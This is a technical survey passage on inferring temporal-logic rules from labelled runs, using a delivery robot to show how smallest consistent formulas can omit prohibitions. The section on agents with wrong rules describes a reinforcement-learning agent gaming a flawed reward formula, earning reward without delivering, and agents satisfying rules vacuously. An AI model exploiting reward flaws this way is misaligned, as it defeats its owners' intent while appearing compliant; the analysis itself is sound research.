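This argument assumes that several propositions can be true at the same step. If each step has exactly one letter, the bits can be placed at successive steps, with one letter for 0 and another for 1. The formula X X 1 is then true when the third bit is 1. Each letter in the formula needs at most as many X's as the trace has steps, so the formula's size stays polynomial and the hardness remains.

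### Why small rules escape

The formulas in this proof are much larger than those needed to describe errands. For RSA with 1,024-bit primes, each example has about 4.2 million bits, and the formula grows with that number. By contrast, a formula with nine nodes can mention at most five propositions.

For any fixed size limit, a learner can try every formula in polynomial time, and by the sample-size bound, any formula consistent with enough examples predicts well. So an efficient learner exists for every fixed size, and the cryptographic result can't apply. This search can still be impractical with thousands of propositions, but a learner allowed to return a larger formula can sometimes avoid it, for example when the rule is a list of requirements.

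### Where the examples come from

All the positive results in this section assume that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the runs the learned rule will later classify. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes that the theory also requires correct labels. The owner's demonstrations rarely meet these conditions, because people choose what to show.

Even when the conditions hold, a rule with low error can be useless. For example, if nearly all random runs enter the restricted room, a rule that rejects every run is almost always right. Kearns and Valiant avoid this problem by drawing acceptable and unacceptable examples separately and requiring low error on each kind.

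It is harder to deal with runs at work that come from a different source than the examples. Suppose each run is at most ten times as likely when the robot is at work as it was among the examples. The error can then be up to ten times as large, so a 5% error could rise to 50%. Guaranteeing 5% at work takes about ten times as many examples, or roughly 11,700 for formulas of size 15. If the door to the restricted room was shut during every example, no multiple of the original error limits the error at work, because runs through that room had probability zero among the examples. The learner could leave out G¬r and still have no error on runs like the examples.

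The robot can also cause the change itself. Suppose it learns from people's runs and then looks for the fastest run that its formula accepts. If the formula wrongly permits a shortcut through the restricted room, but people almost never took that shortcut, the formula's error on their runs is tiny. The robot may still take the shortcut on every delivery.

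## How can a rule that fits every example still be wrong?

Many formulas usually fit the same sample, and they can disagree about runs outside it. The smallest one may well be wrong. For the delivery robot, an exact learner with unlimited time returns the smallest formula, which rejects a good delivery and accepts a run through the restricted room. Heuristic learners, mislabelled runs and faulty sensors can add further errors.

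### The smallest formula for the four delivery runs

The owner accepted a·b and e·a·b, and rejected b·a and a·r·b. With the letters a, b, r and e and the operators ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨ and U, there are 132 formulas of size three or less. None of them fits all four labels. In this table, x and y stand for any letters:

| Formulas | Why none of them fits |
|---|---|
| x, x ∧ y | The acceptable runs start with different letters. |
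| ¬x | Rejecting b·a requires x = b, but rejecting a·r·b requires x = a. |
| x ∨ y | Only a ∨ e accepts both good runs, and it also accepts a·r·b. |
| x U y | If y = a, the formula accepts a·r·b. Otherwise only a U b accepts a·b, and it rejects e·a·b. |
| X x | The acceptable runs have different second letters. |
| ¬X x, X¬x | Rejecting b·a requires x = a, but rejecting a·r·b requires x = r. |
| F x | Accepting a·b requires x = a or x = b, and b·a contains both. |
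| ¬F x, G¬x | Accepting both good runs requires x = r, which accepts b·a. |
| G x | No letter fills the whole of a·b. |
| ¬G x, F¬x | These accept b·a whatever x is. |
| XF x, FX x, FG x, GF x | Accepting a·b requires x = b, which accepts a·r·b. |
| XG x | Accepting a·b requires x = b, which rejects e·a·b. |
| XX x, GX x | These are false on a·b whatever x is. |
| ¬¬x, FF x, GG x | These mean the same as x, F x and G x. |

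At size four, the formula X(a U b) fits every example. It means that from step 2 on, the robot only picks up until it delivers. This is true of a·b, where the delivery comes at step 2, and of e·a·b, where the robot picks up at step 2 and delivers at step 3. It is false of b·a, where no delivery comes after step 1, and of a·r·b, where the robot is in the restricted room at step 2.

But the small formula X(a U b) is false on a·e·b, where the robot picks up the parcel, pauses and then delivers it. The owner would accept that run, and so does the target rule, G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b). X(a U b) is true on r·b, where the robot enters the restricted room and then makes a delivery without having picked anything up. Of the 64 possible three-step runs, the target rule accepts seven, X(a U b) accepts 20, and only six are accepted by both.

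Two other formulas of size four, e ∨ X b and e U X b, also fit the examples. Both also reject a·e·b and accept r·b, so the learner would do no better by breaking the tie differently.

This failure occurs because none of the four runs has a pause between pickup and delivery, and none starts in the restricted room. NP-hardness does not cause it. A person can check the 132 smaller formulas by hand, and a proof that P = NP would not change the answer.

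### Formulas assembled from pieces

Heuristic learners often solve small parts of the problem and join the results. Neider and Gavran built one around decision trees. It runs their exact learner on a few traces at a time, until every positive trace differs from every negative trace on at least one of the resulting formulas. A standard algorithm then arranges these formulas in a tree. To classify a trace, you check the formula at the top, follow the branch for "true" or "false" to the next formula, and continue until you reach a label.

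Neider and Gavran tested this on 192 samples of 50 to 5,000 traces, generated from common patterns. With the best settings, the tree learner never timed out. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the exact learner's. About 70% were the same size, though a few were four times as large. One of the small formulas in the tree was often the target itself, so a handful of traces was often enough to identify it. They measured size and running time, but not accuracy on new traces.

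When a handful of traces is not enough, a piece can have the same flaw as X(a U b), and the tree then patches it. Suppose the owner adds a·e·b as an acceptable run. A tree could keep X(a U b) at the top and, for runs that fail it, check whether the robot pauses at step 2. Written out as a formula, that is

X(a U b) ∨ (¬X(a U b) ∧ X e).

The patched formula has 13 nodes and fits all five runs, but the patch fixes little beyond the one run that caused trouble. The formula still accepts r·b, and it rejects a·a·e·b, where the robot picks up twice before pausing and delivering.

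A much smaller formula, ¬(b ∨ X r), also fits the five runs. It has five nodes and means that the robot neither delivers at step 1 nor enters the restricted room at step 2. It correctly accepts a·a·e·b, which the tree rejects, but it also accepts a run in which the robot does nothing, a mistake the tree doesn't make.

Divide-and-conquer learners split the sample into subsets. According to Neider and Roy, the GPU learner from the comparison with Bolt does this on large samples, learning a formula for each subset in parallel and joining the formulas with Boolean operators. The smaller the subsets, the closer this comes to memorising. If each subset had only one positive and one negative trace, the learner could return (a ∧ X b) ∨ e for the original four delivery runs, which is the same list of differences that the easy construction produces.

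### Neural learners, and a test on new traces

Other learners train a neural network to classify the traces and then read a formula off its weights. Neider and Roy explain that these methods can't guarantee a formula consistent with the sample, although they can find reasonable formulas in large, noisy datasets. They describe two learners that treat a trace as a chain of nodes passing information to each other. One may extract a formula that doesn't match its network. The other restricts the weights so that a matching formula always exists, but the network may still misclassify some examples.

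Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, designed a network whose units behave like soft temporal operators. Each unit works backwards from the end of the trace, combining what is true now, what is true at the next step, and its own output for the next step. For F p, the unit gives p and its own output for the next step a weight of 1 each and switches on if the total exceeds 0.5, so it is on if p is true now or the unit is on at the next step. Raising the threshold to 1.5 turns F p into G p, because both must then hold.

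After training, a program rounds each unit's output to true or false, lists its behavior in a truth table, and converts the table into a formula. The initial formulas averaged 3.3 million symbols. Two simplification programs reduced the average to 650 and then to 17. The final formulas were on average 1% less accurate than the networks.

Walke and colleagues then compared learned formulas with known targets on new traces. They drew random target formulas of size 2 to 15 over three propositions, up to 50 of each size. Each training sample had 500 positive and 500 negative traces of 15 steps, and each learner had five minutes per target. The competitors were an exact learner based on a SAT solver and a variant that looked for the formula that misclassified the fewest traces.

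The neural learner's formulas stayed highly accurate at every target size. The exact learner ran out of time on most targets larger than size three. The variant never got beyond formulas of size three either, yet it was only slightly less accurate than the neural learner. One target of size eight consisted of three parts joined by "or", one of which was just b. The neural learner recovered the target exactly. The variant returned only b, which classified 91% of the traces correctly but left out everything temporal about the rule.

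Walke and colleagues first trained on random traces alone, and the learners reliably learned shortcuts that missed the target. Results were much better after they added a "characteristic sample", a set of traces chosen so that only one automaton of the right size fits it. Constructing such a set requires knowing the target, so a robot's owner can't count on having one.

This experiment can't show whether minimal formulas do better than larger ones. The neural learner's formulas were larger and slightly more accurate, but the time limit restricted its competitors to formulas smaller than most of the targets. A fair test would run an exact and a heuristic learner on the same samples, let both finish, and score both on new traces. Neither Neider and Gavran nor Walke and colleagues did this.

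### Wrong labels and corrupted traces

So far every label has been correct. If the owner mislabels even one run, the target rule no longer fits the sample, and an exact learner will return something else.

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021), Gaglione, Neider and colleagues let the learner misclassify up to a set fraction of the sample and look for the smallest formula within that limit. They tested this method and a decision-tree version on 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces, first with correct labels and then with up to 5% of them flipped. They limited each run to 15 minutes. The sizes given here count distinct subformulas and are averaged over the runs that finished.

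| Learner | Timeouts, correct labels | Average size | Timeouts, flipped labels | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no errors allowed | 36 | 3.8 | 124 | 6.0 |
| Smallest formula with at most 5% errors | 27 | 2.9 | 87 | 3.0 |
| Smallest formula with at most 10% errors | 26 | 2.6 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Decision tree, at most 5% errors, loosest setting | 7 | 30.9 | 38 | 56.6 |

When some labels were flipped, the exact learner timed out on 84% of the samples, because a formula that reproduces arbitrary mistakes has to be large. The decision tree finished on about three quarters of the samples, but its formulas had 57 distinct subformulas on average, compared with six or fewer for the other learners.

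Even when all the labels were correct, the formulas shrank as the error limit rose, which means that the learner was ignoring some correct labels. Suppose the owner labels 100 runs and rejects four of them only because the robot entered the restricted room. A learner that is allowed to misclassify 5% of the runs can ignore all four rejections. F(a ∧ F b) then fits well enough, and because it has five nodes and the full rule has nine, the learner will never return the full rule. Such a learner can most easily ignore rare violations, even serious ones. Gaglione and colleagues didn't report accuracy on new traces, so their results don't show how often this happens.

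The record of a run can be wrong even when its label is right. Suppose a sensor misses the restricted room and logs a·r·b as a·e·b. The owner still rejects the run, so the log shows an acceptable delivery with a negative label. The target rule therefore doesn't fit this sample, although X(a U b) does.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes address this problem in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*. They assume that each logged trace differs from the real one in at most k recorded facts. For each logged trace, their learner considers every trace within that distance, and the formula must classify at least one of them correctly. With two propositions, two steps and k = 1, there are five possible real traces for each logged one.

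They compared this learner with the one by Gaglione and colleagues, and with a version of the latter that had to use certain propositions. They wrote a target, generated traces from it, corrupted the traces, and compared the learned formulas with the target by eye. Half of the ten cases were:

| Target | Gaglione and colleagues' learner | With required propositions | Learner that allows for corruption |
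|---|---|---|---|
| G(q → G p) | ¬q | q → G p | G(q → p) |
| G¬p | G p | ¬p | ¬p |
| F p | p | p | p |
| F q → (p U q) | q | p U q | p U q |
| G((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling) | ¬hot U X hot | G(cooling → F occupied) | G(cooling → occupied) |

Fahim and colleagues conclude that their formulas tend to be closer to the targets, and the table supports that. But none of the three methods found a formula equivalent to the target in any of the ten cases. Even the target "p at some point" became "p at the first step". The error limit may be partly responsible, since it let the learners misclassify between 14% and 25% of the sample, which favours very small formulas.

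The learned rule in the last row is plausible but misleading. The target rule requires the air conditioning to be on at the next step whenever a room is hot and occupied. The learned rule lets the air conditioning run only when someone is in the room, so a controller that never switches it on satisfies the rule.

### Letting the user constrain the formula

*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that moves between regions A and B and should avoid a dangerous region R. In the positive trace, the robot visits A and then stays in B. In the negative trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. The formula A ∧ X(G B) fits both traces. It requires the robot to start in A and stay in B from then on, but it doesn't mention R, the region the negative trace was meant to show the robot should avoid. A alone is a smaller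 formula that also fits. When examples leave this much open, the user could supply something besides examples.

Their other main example is a program with two processes that must never be in a "critical section" of the code at the same time. Given a log of one correct run, Neider and Gavran's exact learner may return the formula "process 0 is at its first line" instead of this rule. Every run starts there, so more correct runs need not change the answer. Requiring the form G φ ("φ always holds") helps only a little, because a learner can then return "process 0 is at its first line again and again".

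Zhang and colleagues' program, ATLAS, lets the user constrain the formula's syntax tree. The user can require certain operators or propositions, forbid others, and rank goals such as "use these propositions as much as possible" above "keep the formula small". For the two processes, the analyst asks for a formula G φ with no temporal operators inside φ and as many mentions of the critical sections as possible. ATLAS then finds

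G¬(c₀ ∧ c₁),

where cᵢ means that process i is in its critical section. That is the intended rule.

ATLAS can also repair an existing rule. Suppose a robot arm has the rule "reach green, never touch red", and its designer now wants it to visit blue as well. If ATLAS is given new demonstrations and instructed to keep as much of the old formula as possible, it returns F green ∧ G¬red ∧ F blue.

The same remedy works on the delivery robot. Suppose the owner knows only that the rule has the form "never x, and y and later z", or

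G¬x ∧ F(y ∧ F z).

The letters can be filled in 64 ways. The acceptable runs contain a, b and e, so x must be r. To accept a·b and reject b·a, y must be a and z must be b. Only the owner's rule is left, so the same four runs from which the exact learner inferred a wrong rule are now enough to identify the right one.

Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the program found a formula from a list of intended answers, which is a stricter test than consistency with the sample. They compared ATLAS with two other programs, Flie and LTLSketcher. Flie listed consistent formulas until it reached an intended one. LTLSketcher, which fills gaps in a template, had one attempt. The time limit was three minutes.

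| Problems | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes | 30 of 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Voting machine | 10 of 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairing a robot arm's rule | 20 of 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Relaxing a safety rule | 53 of 78 | 30 | 11 |
| All | 113 of 138 | 35 | 13 |

The extra options cost little speed. On 485 ordinary problems without constraints, ATLAS was at least as fast as Flie in 86% of cases.

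The comparison favors ATLAS, though, because Zhang and colleagues built the problems themselves and chose constraints that suited the answers, a possible bias they acknowledge. ATLAS is also mainly for experts and people who build tools. An analyst who asks for an invariant about the two critical sections has nearly written the rule already, and a robot's owner who can't write a formula probably can't describe its syntax tree either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate constraints from plain English, but they leave that for future work.

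### What an agent does with a wrong rule

A wrong formula may do little harm if someone notices the error, but it matters more when a program uses the formula to train an agent. Bathie and colleagues distinguish between using a formula to guide a reinforcement learning agent and using it to constrain one.

Suppose X(a U b) guides the delivery robot, which receives a reward as soon as its run satisfies the formula. The robot starts at the delivery point, and the parcel is two steps away. The run e·e·a·e·e·b is a correct delivery, but it violates the formula because the robot is still driving at step 2. The run e·b satisfies the formula, even though the robot only waits for one step and then makes a delivery without the parcel. A good learning algorithm will find that run and repeat it, so the robot will earn the reward every time without delivering the parcel. If the formula were used as a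 constraint instead, it would block the correct delivery and still allow r·b.

*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* concluded in 2017 that a well-designed agent will exploit any flaw in its reward function that helps it score higher. This conclusion is based on argument rather than experiment.

Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent can satisfy a formula that has little effect on its behavior. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examines agents trained with temporal-logic rules. In one experiment, agents trained with three different reward mechanisms all earned the same return, and those that satisfied the rule reached the goal without falling into a hole. They still differed in how much of the rule affected what they did, because an agent can satisfy "if p, then q" by never letting p happen. The map didn't force them to avoid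 p, since another route with the same return would have made p happen. An agent could satisfy the learned air-conditioning rule in the same way, and anyone who checked only whether it satisfied the rule would give it a perfect score.

That experiment tested how agents use a rule, not whether someone had inferred the rule correctly. Walke, Fahim, Zhang and their colleagues all ended their studies once they had a formula. None of them trained an agent on a wrongly inferred rule and then checked its runs against the intended one, so their results can't show how often a small error in a formula ruins the task.

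## Is the smallest consistent rule a good guess at what the person meant?

When there are few examples, the smallest consistent formula is often a poor guess at what the person meant. It leaves out anything the examples don't require, and a person's examples rarely require everything they care about. Researchers can defend the choice on the grounds that the formula will be right given enough examples, that people can read and correct it, and that human concepts tend to be simple. These points are partly true, but many other ways of choosing a formula are also right given enough examples, and the evidence about readers and concepts is weaker than researchers tend to assume.

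### The smallest formula is right in the end

If the person labels every trace correctly, a learner that always returns the smallest consistent formula will eventually find the rule. Suppose the rule has size k. With a fixed set of letters, only finitely many formulas have size k or less, and each one that differs in meaning from the rule disagrees with it on some trace. Once the sample contains such a trace for each formula that differs, every consistent formula of size k or less means the same as the rule. The rule is consistent with the sample, so the smallest consistent formula has size k or less and must be correct. The learner's answer will stay correct as more examples are added.

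One trace can rule out many wrong formulas, so a few well-chosen traces can be enough. Roy and Huang started with ten random traces and a smallest formula that fit them, then had a program pick further traces to separate the remaining candidates. For seven-node targets, with up to 5.1 million candidates, it took about 11 more traces on average to leave only formulas equivalent to the target. For two-node targets, the average was less than one.

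A person's demonstrations may never include the traces that matter, and the argument doesn't limit how many demonstrations it could take before they appear. If the owner labels a thousand runs and none enters the restricted room, F(a ∧ F b) fits all thousand and is four nodes smaller than the delivery rule, G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b). The sample-size bound for random runs covers only runs like those in the sample, so it doesn't help.

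The argument also has little to do with size. A learner that returns the first formula that fits the traces will converge under any ordering that puts only finitely many formulas before each one, because enough traces will refute every wrong formula ahead of the target. A learner that counted "never x" as a single node would converge too, and it would reach many safety rules sooner. Convergence is therefore a reason to have some fixed order of preference, but not a reason to choose this particular measure of size.

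Work on reward machines, which are automata that compute an agent's reward from what has happened so far, offers a similar guarantee. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, let an agent infer the smallest suitable automaton while it learns the task. The method uses Angluin's L* algorithm, which asks about particular traces, so the proof doesn't count smaller automata as the argument above counts formulas. But it has the same weakness, since it relies on the agent eventually seeing every trace that its surroundings allow. To ensure this, the proof requires attempts of at least

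2^(M+1) · (A + 1) − 1

steps, where M is the number of states in the environment and A is the number of memory states in the automaton. One of the test environments is an office map with 108 cells. For a rule with four memory states, like the delivery rule, each attempt would need about 3 × 10³³ steps.

In practice, Xu and colleagues used attempts of 200 to 800 steps on that map, and the agent still learned to perform all three of its tasks optimally after 0.2 to 4 million steps in total. But the agent could try things out and see what reward each attempt earned, which a learner with a fixed set of demonstrations can't do.

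### Can people read short formulas?

In an early hardness paper, Bordais and colleagues invoked Occam's razor in saying that small formulas are less complex and therefore easy to understand. Small formulas could be easy to understand even if they were usually wrong. Their readability helps identify what the person meant only if people notice when a short formula is wrong.

Size clearly matters when two formulas have the same meaning. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, asked people to describe the formula

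G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)),

which has nine nodes, as many as the delivery rule. On a finite trace, every red light requires another one two steps later, so the trace would never be able to end. The formula therefore means that the red light never comes on, which an exact learner would write as G¬red. Seven of the answers missed this. One respondent, for instance, thought that the formula only required the trace to have at least three steps.

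But short formulas also mislead people. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students on a logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL. The questions were about simple things such as a panel with three coloured lights. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 later students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
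| Put an English sentence into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. When reading them, people had particular trouble with "until". Nine of the 11 later students thought that φ U ψ could be true even if ψ never happened. Someone with this belief would think X(a U b), one of the smallest formulas for the four delivery runs, allows the robot to keep picking things up and never deliver.

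Others read an "always" into formulas that don't have one. The formula red → XXX red only concerns a red light at the first step, but they took it to apply whenever the light is red. An owner who made this mistake would read ¬b, which only forbids a delivery at step 1, as a ban on all deliveries. Greenman and colleagues sorted the errors by misconception, not by formula size, so their results don't show whether larger formulas cause more of them. But red → XXX red has only six nodes, so even a small formula can be misread.

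*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether a specification's size predicted errors in interpreting it. The study asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, whether a specification guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to LTL. Participants could answer that the specification guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a loss. On average they were right 45% of the time.

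Neither the depth of the syntax tree nor the number of symbols significantly predicted mistakes, though there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on more complex specifications. Every specification had at least 17 symbols, so the experiment didn't test how people handle formulas as short as X(a U b).

The direction of the mistakes is more worrying for a learner that returns small formulas, because participants tended to approve specifications. When a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. X(a U b) would pass such a check, because a·b satisfies it and is a good delivery. To find the problem, the owner has to think of r·b, where the robot enters the restricted room and then delivers without the parcel.

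Presenting the specifications in English or as decision trees didn't significantly improve accuracy. This casts some doubt on Neider and Gavran's expectation that their larger decision trees would stay readable because of their rule-like structure. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

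*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results. People with no training in logic could use an interactive tool to ask LTLf queries about an agent driving among other cars and understand the results, and they improved with practice. However, some didn't understand constraints on the agent's run and mostly ignored them. Prohibitions such as G¬r are constraints of this kind, so these people might not notice if one were missing.

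### Do people think in simple rules?

If people's concepts are simple, a small formula might be a good guess even when nobody can check it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which people learn to sort objects into two groups. Jacob Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000) found that concepts with longer shortest Boolean formulas were harder to learn, where length is the number of times features occur in the formula.

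A classic 1961 study tested six concepts, each of which picks out four of eight objects that differ in three features, such as shape, size and colour. People find a single-feature concept such as "black" easiest, then a concept like "black triangles and white squares", then three irregular ones. In the hardest concept, changing any one feature of an object always moves it into or out of the concept. Feldman gave these concepts lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty.

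The match depends on two choices, though. Feldman's method of shortening formulas didn't always find the shortest one. One of the three irregular concepts can be written as

(¬x ∧ ¬z) ∨ (¬y ∧ z),

which mentions only four features, so its length is the same as that of the easier concept before it. The match also depends on using only "and", "or" and "not". If "exclusive or" is available as well, the hardest concept shrinks from ten features to three, and it should then be easier than it is. The results therefore support a particular notation in which short rules are easy, and that notation has no temporal operators.

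Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning*, proposed a model in which people consider many rules at once. Longer rules start with lower weights. The examples then raise or lower the weights, and the model classifies a new object by a weighted vote. Its predictions fit people's judgements well in several earlier experiments. In this model, a slightly longer rule keeps some influence, whereas an exact learner drops every rule that is even one node larger than the smallest consistent one.

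Neither study involved temporal rules, since participants saw all the features of an object at once and no concept depended on the order of events. The studies also measured how easily people learn a concept that an experimenter has chosen. A robot's owner has usually known the rules of the house for years and may want many of them at once, even if they would be hard for someone else to learn from examples.

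The rules people write give more direct evidence. In Dwyer and colleagues' survey of software requirements, the five-node rule "q follows every p" appeared 241 times in its basic form, while the two-node rule "p at some point" appeared only 12 times. This is partly because the longer pattern can be filled in with any pair of propositions, and the shorter one only with a single proposition. But with 21 or fewer equally likely propositions, a particular rule of the longer kind is still more common than a particular rule of the shorter kind. A learner that minimises size will nevertheless pick the shorter rule whenever both fit.

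### "Smallest" depends on the notation

G p has two nodes and XX p has three, so a learner that minimizes formula size chooses "always p" over "p at step 3" when both fit the data. But G is only an abbreviation. In a version of LTL without F and G, "always p" is written ¬(true U ¬p), which has five nodes, so the same learner chooses "p at step 3".

The choice of operators can change what the robot may do. Suppose the owner accepts e·e·e, where nothing happens for three steps, and rejects e·e·r. With G available, the smallest consistent formula is G e, which means nothing ever happens. Without F and G, it is XX e, which means nothing happens at step 3. A robot with the second rule may enter the restricted room at step 4. The examples and labels are the same in both cases, and the owner has no say in which operators the programmer included.

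Adding operators has similar effects. The language in Bordais and colleagues' early paper includes W, or "weak until", where φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never holds. The precedence rule, "p never holds before q has", has seven nodes as F p → (¬p U q) but only four as ¬p W q. Adding W therefore makes the precedence rule smaller than the five-node response rule instead of larger.

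The size of a rule's formula also depends on whether traces are finite or infinite. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who must eat some ice cream before it melts whenever she wants it. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, the rule is G(w → F e), which has five nodes. On infinite traces, the formula also has to describe the melting, and their version has 22 nodes.

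Counting distinct subformulas, as Neider and Gavran do, changes the order again:

| Formula | Meaning | Nodes | Distinct subformulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G¬r | a pickup at some point, and never the restricted room | 6 | 6 |
| a ∧ X(a ∧ X a) | pickups at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |

By the first measure the more sensible rule is smaller, and by the second it is larger.

These differences matter less with more data, and with enough traces either notation leads to the right rule. Replacing a G with its definition adds three nodes, so replacing every G makes a formula less than four times as large. But when the target has nine nodes and there are only a few traces, a difference of three nodes can decide the result.

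### Formulas of the same size can disagree

Several formulas may tie for smallest. Neider and Gavran note that their learner does not rank these formulas, and they leave choosing among them to future work. Their program can list further formulas on request, so a user would at least find out about the tie.

An example in Bordais and colleagues' hardness proof shows how different the tied formulas can be. Both x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ and (x₁ ↔ x₂) → x₃ fit the same sample and have five nodes. They differ only when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. If each proposition meant that a particular alarm was on, the first formula would require at least one alarm to be on, and the second would also rule out the case where only the first two are on.

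Three formulas of size four tie as the smallest that fit the four delivery runs. The table below compares them with the target and with two formulas of size five that also fit, across all 64 possible runs of three steps.

| Formula | Size | Runs misclassified | Runs accepted that enter the restricted room |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(a U b) | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| e U X b | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| e ∨ X b | 4 | 27 | 13 |
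| ¬(b ∨ F r) | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| ¬(b ∨ X r) | 5 | 31 | 18 |
| G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b) (target) | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest formulas make between 15 and 27 errors, so the result depends heavily on which one the program happens to return. The small formula with the fewest errors, ¬(b ∨ F r), has five nodes, one more than the smallest. It means that the robot doesn't deliver at step 1 and never enters the restricted room, so it contains the whole prohibition. But a learner that simply preferred size five would do no better, because ¬(b ∨ X r) is the same size and makes the most errors of all.

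### Do smaller rules predict better?

Murphy and Pazzani (1994) studied this question with decision trees in *Exploring the Decision Forest*. They used a parallel computer to build every tree consistent with a set of training examples, for several artificial problems and two real ones. On many of the problems, the smallest consistent trees were, on average, less accurate on new examples than slightly larger ones.

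In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Webb (1996) enlarged decision trees produced by a standard learning program. The new branches changed predictions only in regions without training examples, so each larger tree classified the training examples exactly as before. The new predictions were based on the idea that similar objects probably belong to the same class. The larger trees were more accurate on average across a range of common test problems.

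Domingos (1999), in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery*, argued that people confuse two versions of the razor. He accepted preferring simple models because people can understand them, but rejected the claim that simpler models are more accurate, both as a general principle and as a rule of thumb. The usual theoretical support for that claim is the sample-size bound. But the bound depends on how many candidates the learner has, chosen before it sees the data, so a small set of very long formulas would do as well as an equally small set of short ones. Domingos recommended using knowledge about the subject to limit the candidates. For a delivery robot, that might mean considering only rules with a prohibition and a sequence of tasks.

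Needham and Dowe (2001) replied in *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* that the critics had measured simplicity badly by counting nodes. They instead measured the bits needed to describe a tree, plus the data given the tree, and found that shorter descriptions did go with better predictions. Formula size counts each operator or proposition in an LTL formula as one node, but a similar measure for LTL would count three bits for picking one of eight operators and about ten for picking one of 1,000 propositions.

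A weaker reading of Webb's experiment is that similarity between objects provides useful information that size leaves out. Size could then still be a reasonable guide when a learner has no other information. Even so, these results weaken the case for exact learners of temporal rules, which rank formulas only by their number of nodes. The experiments were on decision trees, and a direct test on LTL would have to compare the accuracy of all consistent formulas of each size. This should be feasible for small formulas, since Roy and Huang's program already lists millions of them.

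### A prohibition needs its own counterexample

The most serious problem with choosing the smallest formula is that it can omit prohibitions. Suppose a rule of the form φ ∧ G¬r fits the sample, where r means being in the restricted room. If every negative trace violates φ, then φ alone also fits the sample and is four nodes smaller. The learner will therefore return φ ∧ G¬r only if someone has shown it a run that satisfies φ but enters the restricted room, and has labeled that run negative.

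In the running example, that run is a·r·b. Without it, the owner has accepted a·b and e·a·b and rejected only b·a. The smallest consistent formula is then ¬b, which has two nodes and means that the robot doesn't deliver at step 1. No other formula of that size fits. This formula doesn't forbid entering the restricted room or require a delivery, so the robot could spend the entire run in the restricted room without violating it.

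More good runs don't help. Any run that satisfies φ ∧ G¬r also satisfies φ, so an exact learner would still leave out the prohibition after a million careful deliveries. Runs with several faults don't help either, because if the robot enters the restricted room and also fails to deliver, the missing delivery is enough to explain the label.

If a rule has ten prohibitions, even under a single G, the learner can drop any of them unless some negative trace violates that prohibition and no other part of the rule. The owner would need at least ten such traces, including one where the robot's only violation is scalding someone and another where its only violation is breaking a mug.

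The same logic applies to positive requirements such as "deliver the parcel", but their counterexamples are easier to get. A clumsy robot will fail to deliver many times while it is learning, and its owner can label those runs. For a prohibition, nobody wants the robot to scald someone just to provide an example. The owner could describe or simulate such a run, but only after thinking of it. If the learner leaves the delivery requirement out of the rule, the owner will notice the missing parcel, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the robot does the forbidden thing.

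One counterexample may not be enough. With a·r·b in the sample, all three of the smallest formulas still accept r·b, because they reject a·r·b for reasons that have little to do with the room. If the owner also rejects r·b, all three are ruled out, and ¬(b ∨ F r) becomes one of the smallest consistent formulas. It bans the restricted room at every step, so adding r·b as a fifth example can recover the whole prohibition. But the owner has to know to show r·b, and someone who only demonstrates how to do the job properly will never show it.

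## What can be inferred when every demonstration is a correct one?

A learner can infer a useful rule from correct demonstrations alone, but only by assuming something about the person who gave them. Looking for the smallest formula no longer works, because the formula "true", which allows every run, fits any set of good examples. Alternative methods select stricter rules, so they tend to forbid things the person merely happened not to do.

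### Why the smallest formula allows everything

People usually show a robot how to do a job properly, and bad examples can be dangerous to collect. *LATMOS* (2025), which learns automata from successful demonstrations, gives the example of a hospital assistance robot. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) mentions injured patients and pedestrians hit by self-driving cars.

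Suppose the delivery robot's owner shows two good runs, a·b and e·a·b, and no bad ones. The smallest formula that fits both is "true", which has one node. If the learner may use only letters and operators, the smallest formulas that fit are ¬b, ¬r, F a and F b, with two nodes each. None of these formulas requires a pickup before a delivery.

The NP-hardness disappears too, since a program can print "true" and stop. The hard part is now to define a better answer.

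### The strictest rule of limited size

A learner could instead look for the strictest formula that fits, but with no limit on size it would return one that accepts only the demonstrated runs. Roy and colleagues therefore ask for a formula that

- is true on every demonstration,
- has at most n distinct subformulas, and
- is not strictly implied by any other formula that meets the first two conditions.

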